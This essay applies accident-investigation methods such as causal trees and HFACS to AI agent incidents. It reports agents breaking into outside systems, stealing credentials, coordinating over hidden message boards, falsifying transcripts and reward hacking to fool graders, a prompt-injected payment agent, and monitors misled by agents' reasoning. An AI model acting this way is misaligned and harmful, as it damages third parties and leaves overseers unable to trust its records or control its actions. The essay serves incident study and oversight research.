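In each of these methods, the investigator has to decide where to stop asking why. Rasmussen (1991), in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that the causes people identify after an accident depend on a pragmatic rule for ending the analysis, and that this has theoretical, ethical and legal implications. The payment tree stops at the company's instructions. An investigator who looked no further than the trajectory would blame the model instead. One who went on to ask why the company gave an agent access to payments under such loose instructions might identify a manager's deadline as the root cause.

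INRS accepts that the stopping point is a practical choice, and advises investigators to go as far back as they can while still finding realistic measures. This is reasonable for prevention, but much less satisfactory if the result will be used to decide who pays for the loss, because the people drawing the tree may prefer to stop before they reach their own part in the failure.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes this happening in hospitals. Investigators may stop at a cause of "mutual convenience" and leave out causes the organisation has no power to fix. Drug and equipment suppliers can escape attention this way. The vendor of a payment tool or the developer of a model could escape attention in the same way.

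Investigators also tend to find the kinds of cause their method is designed to find, and then to fix those causes. A judge that is allowed to name only an agent and a step cannot report a faulty payment tool. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* makes related objections to describing accidents as chains of events, including that the choice of events is subjective and that such descriptions discount systemic factors.

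Causal trees are open to the same criticism. A French working group produced Icsi's *Facteurs Humains et Organisationnels de la sécurité* (2014) to make causal-tree analysis take better account of human and organisational factors, which suggests that many trees had neglected them. A tree can include such facts, but an investigator can answer the method's two questions without looking for them.

Hindsight affects which facts seem worth recording. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) discusses how knowing the outcome affects people's readiness to attribute it to error. In the payment run, the unknown payee at step 19 looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows about the fraud. But if many honest suppliers are paid under a parent company's name, the agent may have seen unfamiliar payees in many successful runs. Hindsight can still influence an investigator's choice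 of facts under INRS's ban on judgements, which rules out statements such as "the agent was careless".

### Whether the investigations prevent anything

Peerally and colleagues are mainly concerned that root cause analysis in health care does not stop accidents from recurring. They describe a hospital where a patient having cataract surgery received the wrong lens. The investigation found that an assistant had brought a second lens into the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a new protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, and added training and a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient there received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen.

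They attribute such results partly to the remedies, since investigators often settle for reminders and similar administrative measures. By the estimates they cite, hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the recommended actions. They also object to the name "root cause analysis" because it implies a single cause.

The same temptation exists with agents, because adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort. In the hypothetical controlled test of the payment, a general reminder may have had no effect.

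Peerally and colleagues call root cause analysis promising and do not want hospitals to abandon it. They recommend using professional investigators, analyzing many incidents together and checking whether the remedies work. Practitioners have defended it too, as the consultancy Patient Safety Solutions did in *Trolling the RCA* (2017). Much of the evidence against root cause analysis concerns hurried local investigations, so it is a weaker guide to what a skilled team could achieve.

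### How far investigators agree

Researchers have measured agreement between coders for HFACS more often than for most such schemes. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, gave 125 trained coders 95 short statements of causes from real accident reports. Pairs of coders agreed on which of the four tiers applied 84.8% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.79) and on which of the 19 categories applied 68.7% of the time (alpha = 0.67).

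Coders agreed much less on some categories. Alpha was 0.82 for "failed to correct a known problem" but only 0.46 for "decision error" and 0.56 for "skill-based error". The coders often confused the last two. On three of the five statements that they most often called decision errors, 18% to 31% of coders chose skill-based error instead. The distinction resembles the one between an agent's planning errors and its execution errors, which annotators also find hard to apply without detailed rules.

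In the journal version of the study, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) conclude that HFACS is reliable, though they see room for better training. That conclusion seems reasonable for the four tiers but rather generous for several of the categories. The coders also had an easier job than an investigator, because someone else had already identified and recorded the causes.

Other results are less favourable. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), air traffic controllers and human factors specialists coded the findings of 14 incident reports after standard training. Agreement on the categories was low in both groups, so expertise in human factors does not seem to have made the coding consistent.

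Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, argued in a letter to a journal that five of the six studies that tested agreement between coders had found HFACS unreliable. Three of these tested a military version with about 150 additional codes. Their overall agreement figures were acceptable, but mostly because coders agreed on the many codes that plainly did not apply. For example, two coders who each choose five of 149 codes, with none in common, still agree on the other 139, or 93%.

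In a reply to Burnham, Scott Shappell, who helped develop HFACS, blamed the poor results on untrained coders, small numbers of cases and the extra codes, which he did not regard as part of HFACS. He also pointed out that some studies had asked coders to find the causes before classifying them. This is a fair defence of the categories, but an investigator has to find causes as well as classify them, and in a long agent trajectory, finding them is usually harder than classifying them.

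High agreement figures in other studies may cover only what happened, not why. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers separately classified 40 hospital investigations and reached a kappa of 0.95 for the type of incident and 0.82 for what went wrong. Only one researcher analysed each report for contributing factors, discussing unclear cases at weekly meetings, so agreement on those factors could not be measured.

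### Adapting the methods to AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this tradition to agents. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding (their word for most of what the harness does). They stay the same from one use to the next.
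- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page containing an injection.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues use the term for behaviour only, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are closest to the harm. In the payment case, the inadequate plan at step 3 would be a decision-making error, and treating hidden text as an instruction at step 9 would be an understanding error. Ignoring the confirmation at step 19 would be an action error, because their list puts failure to respond to tool feedback under that heading. How the harness presents invoices is a system factor, and the hidden text and the permissive payment tool are contextual factors.

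Some causes fit more than one group. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose the group that best suggests a remedy, or to use both. This helps analysts find remedies, but it will probably lower agreement between investigators, as unclear boundaries between categories did with HFACS. Ezell and colleagues do not report testing agreement.

They also list the records that an investigator would need to tell the possible causes apart.

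| Records | Examples | Use in the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the agent read, reasoning traces, actions and times, with separate logs for parts of the harness | Show whether the hidden text reached the model and what the model wrote next |
| System documentation and access | Exact model version, settings, change logs and access for reruns | Show whether a recent update had removed a filter, and allow a faithful rerun |
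| Tool information | Version, instructions, permissions, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Show whether the tool's documentation had promised a payee check |

An incident report could contain a redacted log, while the developer keeps the full one for investigators who request it. Storage periods may be too short for this. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, stored nothing for some approved customers. A supplier might take longer than 30 days to notice a missing payment. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or could do more harm, such as in financial decisions.

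They illustrate the need for records with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. Public information shows that the harness stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. A developer might fix these two errors differently, and the model's reasoning trace could help to distinguish them.

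### Interviews and reruns

Interviews are central to the older methods. INRS tells investigators to explain that they are not looking for someone to blame, then ask how the work is normally done and what was different this time. An investigator can ask a model the same questions, but the model generates its answer from the record, not from memory of the run. Even the reasoning it wrote during the run is imperfect evidence. Ezell and colleagues note that such reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its action.

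A model's explanation is therefore best treated as one more hypothesis. If the explanation is that the hidden text looked official, the investigator can make the wording less official and see whether the model still copies the account.

Some HFACS categories, such as physical environment, physiological state and fitness for duty, make little sense for a language model. A promise not to assign blame will not make a model more candid, though it may still matter to the developers and managers the investigator interviews.

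In other respects, agents are easier to investigate than people. An investigator can learn what is usual from the logs of other runs instead of relying on someone's description of normal work. If the agent planned a lookup in 90 of its last 100 payments, the plan without one at step 3 was a variation, but if it never plans a lookup, the plan was a state and the company should expect the same weakness in every payment. Cutting the record off at step 3, as in the planning test, also avoids much of the hindsight that affects human investigators.

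The greatest advantage is that an investigator can rerun the agent to answer INRS's question about necessity. In the invented controlled test, the hidden text was necessary for most of the failures but not all. Rerunning the agent could also settle the doubt about step 10. If the investigator deletes the agent's claim to have verified the account and the agent still submits the false payment just as often, the claim does not belong in the tree.

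These tests require the same model version and a similar environment, which a developer may no longer have. They also cover only the part of the tree that a computer can rerun. An investigator who wants to learn why the company gave an agent a payment tool that accepts any account still has to interview the people who chose it.

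## Investigating a serious incident from agent records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can attack a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but some found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of them used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with reduced safeguards.

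Before anyone could explain the intrusion, OpenAI had to establish that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to files that agents had stored with an outside service, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion three days earlier and had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the same storage account. The link between the agents and the intrusion therefore came from matching the two companies' records and did not depend on the agents' own transcripts.

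### The METR and Redwood investigation

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings from six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits to run its models.

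The investigators' account changed as they received more evidence. By the end of the first of three visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they found that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity, about 30% by OpenAI's own check. For the third visit, OpenAI applied a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts in which the agent had used the main message board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators discovered only then that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a joint project, was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

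They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that posted each one. They found the exact posting action for 93 and a likely author for six more, and concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 95% to almost 100%. The transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the activity, because some end early and others lost stretches when the agent's environment restarted from an earlier state.

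The order of events matters when one agent may have copied another, but the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times from points in the transcripts where an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, though the largest was about nine hours.

Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could read them all in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the whole set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to warn a human, and rated each passage it found for importance. Other instances of the model summarised the highest-rated passages and a random sample, and the investigators spot-checked the summaries.

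Wijk and colleagues describe several errors in this work. One instance left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed the falsified tool output, and a later search for tampering missed an agent that the investigators knew had tampered. GPT-5.6 Terra, which sorted the board's messages by project, could not reliably distinguish attempts to alter logs from attempts to trick the grader, so the investigators merged the two categories. Their counts of behaviour are best read as rough estimates.

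The investigators could not rerun the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access even for its own researchers. Their conclusions about causes therefore rest on what the agents read, wrote and did. They could show that an agent joined the attack soon after finding the message board, but not how often the same agent would have attacked Hugging Face if it had not found the board.

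### Altered records and swayed judges

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified tool output. The agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts, and they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test like this. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed known cases and skilful falsification would be harder to see. But preparing the falsification left traces in the transcripts, and the investigators found no sign that agents had tried to disguise their reasoning.

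Most methods of finding a root cause assume that the records are genuine, and falsified output undermines that assumption. In the hypothetical payment run, an investigator checks the agent's claim at step 10 by looking for a register lookup in the tool log. An agent that could falsify the log could add a lookup that never happened. The investigator would then need a record the agent couldn't alter, such as the register's own access log.

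OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but OpenAI does not explain which logs it means.

A transcript can also mislead a judge without containing any false entries. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, the investigators could not rule out that it misled them deliberately, though they noticed no instance of lying.

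Anthropic measured a similar effect in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which concerns intrusions by its own models. In one incident, a monitoring model flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, however, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the agent had not written about the harm it was causing, so removing the reasoning does not always help. Judging each transcript with and without the reasoning and examining the differences would probably work better.

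### The causes each report names

OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the same day. The reports mention many of the same causes but emphasise different ones, partly because the investigators had agreed to leave some subjects out.

| Contributing cause | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that were impossible by mistake | Led agents to look for ways to cheat; the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of tasks are impossible | A main cause; no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
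| Flawed isolation | A shared service let agents discover one another; the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope | Examined in detail, with a long list of repairs |
| Reduced safeguards | The missing filters would probably have blocked many actions, but assessing this was out of scope | In early tests, the production harness and instructions reduced intrusions more than 100-fold |
| A highly persistent model | Some agents ran for days; the origin of their behaviour in training was out of scope | A main cause, traced partly to training |
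| Messages between agents | Central; over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack | A main cause |
| False beliefs about the grader | Central to the agents' motive | Mentioned only as attempts to hide cheating |
| Earlier warnings | Out of scope | Described, but left to a separate review |

The evidence about impossible tasks is strong but not conclusive. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. But agents also work longer on tasks they cannot solve, and OpenAI found that agents used the board more often when they were allowed more reasoning. Neither group reports rerunning the benchmark without the unsolved tasks, which would help to separate the effect of impossible tasks from that of longer work.

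The reports also differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes a search for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think that most agents were trying to learn how the grader worked. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap so much that the labels hardly contradict OpenAI's account.

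Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they thought a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. If they had known this, most would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. The false belief was therefore probably necessary for the attack, but correcting it would have been a poor fix because the agents would still have cheated.

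OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents. Its own chronology makes this harder to accept. Agents had used improvised message boards during training since May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, agents' activity took down the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the significance of the messages. In a causal tree, the use of message boards would be closer to a state than to a variation, and the decision to resume testing would need its own entry.

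### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The prompts stated that the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic considered this closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure, because the agents had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise.

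By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and had revised its diagnosis. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now also blames the models for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could do harm).

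Another incident supports the revised view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfiguration that left the internet open cannot explain those actions.

### Separating confusion from motive

An agent that attacks a real company mainly needs better information if it did so because it sincerely mistook the company for a test target, but it needs different training if it would have attacked anyway. Investigators would naturally check the agent's stated reasoning to tell these cases apart. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

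To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies had not seen the prompt stating that there was no internet access.

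In the OpenAI incident, the agents' reasoning suggests that they knew they lacked permission. Wijk and colleagues had the model check 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described the attack as outside their task, but saw no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was allowed. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

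Investigators can also pause a recorded run and question the model, but its answers depend on how they ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that its operators would not read them. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the translations indicated that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations.

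Changing the evidence and rerunning the agent is more informative. The table shows some of the changes Anthropic made to the recorded runs.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the host was live and not a replica | It never continued by the original route, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated one |
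| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | It stopped in 0% of reruns, compared with 5.5% before |

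Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real but assumed the exercise included it, so it was mistaken about whether it had permission. Mythos 5 had reason to doubt that the target was simulated but continued until the evidence left no doubt that it was real. This behavior fits recklessness better than an honest mistake or a wish to do harm.

The reruns also changed the interpretation of the third case. In the original run, the internal research model recognised a real company and stopped, and Anthropic cited this in July as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic reran the case from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck. But when the instructions included a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its intended target. The lack of this option seems to have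 contributed to the incident, and a developer can easily provide it.

These reruns are limited because they keep the agent's earlier actions in the record and simulate some of the later tool output. Harmful actions are harder to interpret in fully simulated tests, because a model that says its environment is fake is correct.

Training records may show where an agent's motive came from. OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. One agent that was supposed to recreate a software library gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. Reward hacking and probing systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

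Anthropic looked for a similar rise in biased reasoning but did not find one. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

A rise during training does not prove that the rewards produced the later behaviour. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so.

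### Who investigates, and on what terms

In July 2026, METR proposed what an independent investigation should cover after an agent misbehaves. As Wijk and colleagues describe the proposal, investigators should examine what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. Investigators should also consider whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training and how it could be corrected.

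The agreement with OpenAI excluded those last three subjects. At OpenAI's request, it added the question of whether the benchmark had contributed. The question was reasonable, but it directed attention to a cause outside the model, while only OpenAI examined the model's training. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI also had considerable control over the evidence and the text. It chose the period under investigation, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty and had the rest paraphrased. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This statement is a useful safeguard, but readers can't verify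 it.

METR's work also depends on good relations with the companies it investigates. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for its openness. OpenAI extended the original two-day visit twice. Otherwise, the report would have been based on a minority of the activity and missed the falsified transcripts, which is a good argument for allowing more time from the start.

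METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. An extension still requires Anthropic's consent. In July, Anthropic said the two were also discussing access to the models, which would let METR run its own tests.

That access may matter more for finding root causes than additional transcripts. OpenAI has kept the research model in restricted storage, so in principle someone could still run it in a properly sealed environment, without the impossible tasks, and see whether the agents behave differently.
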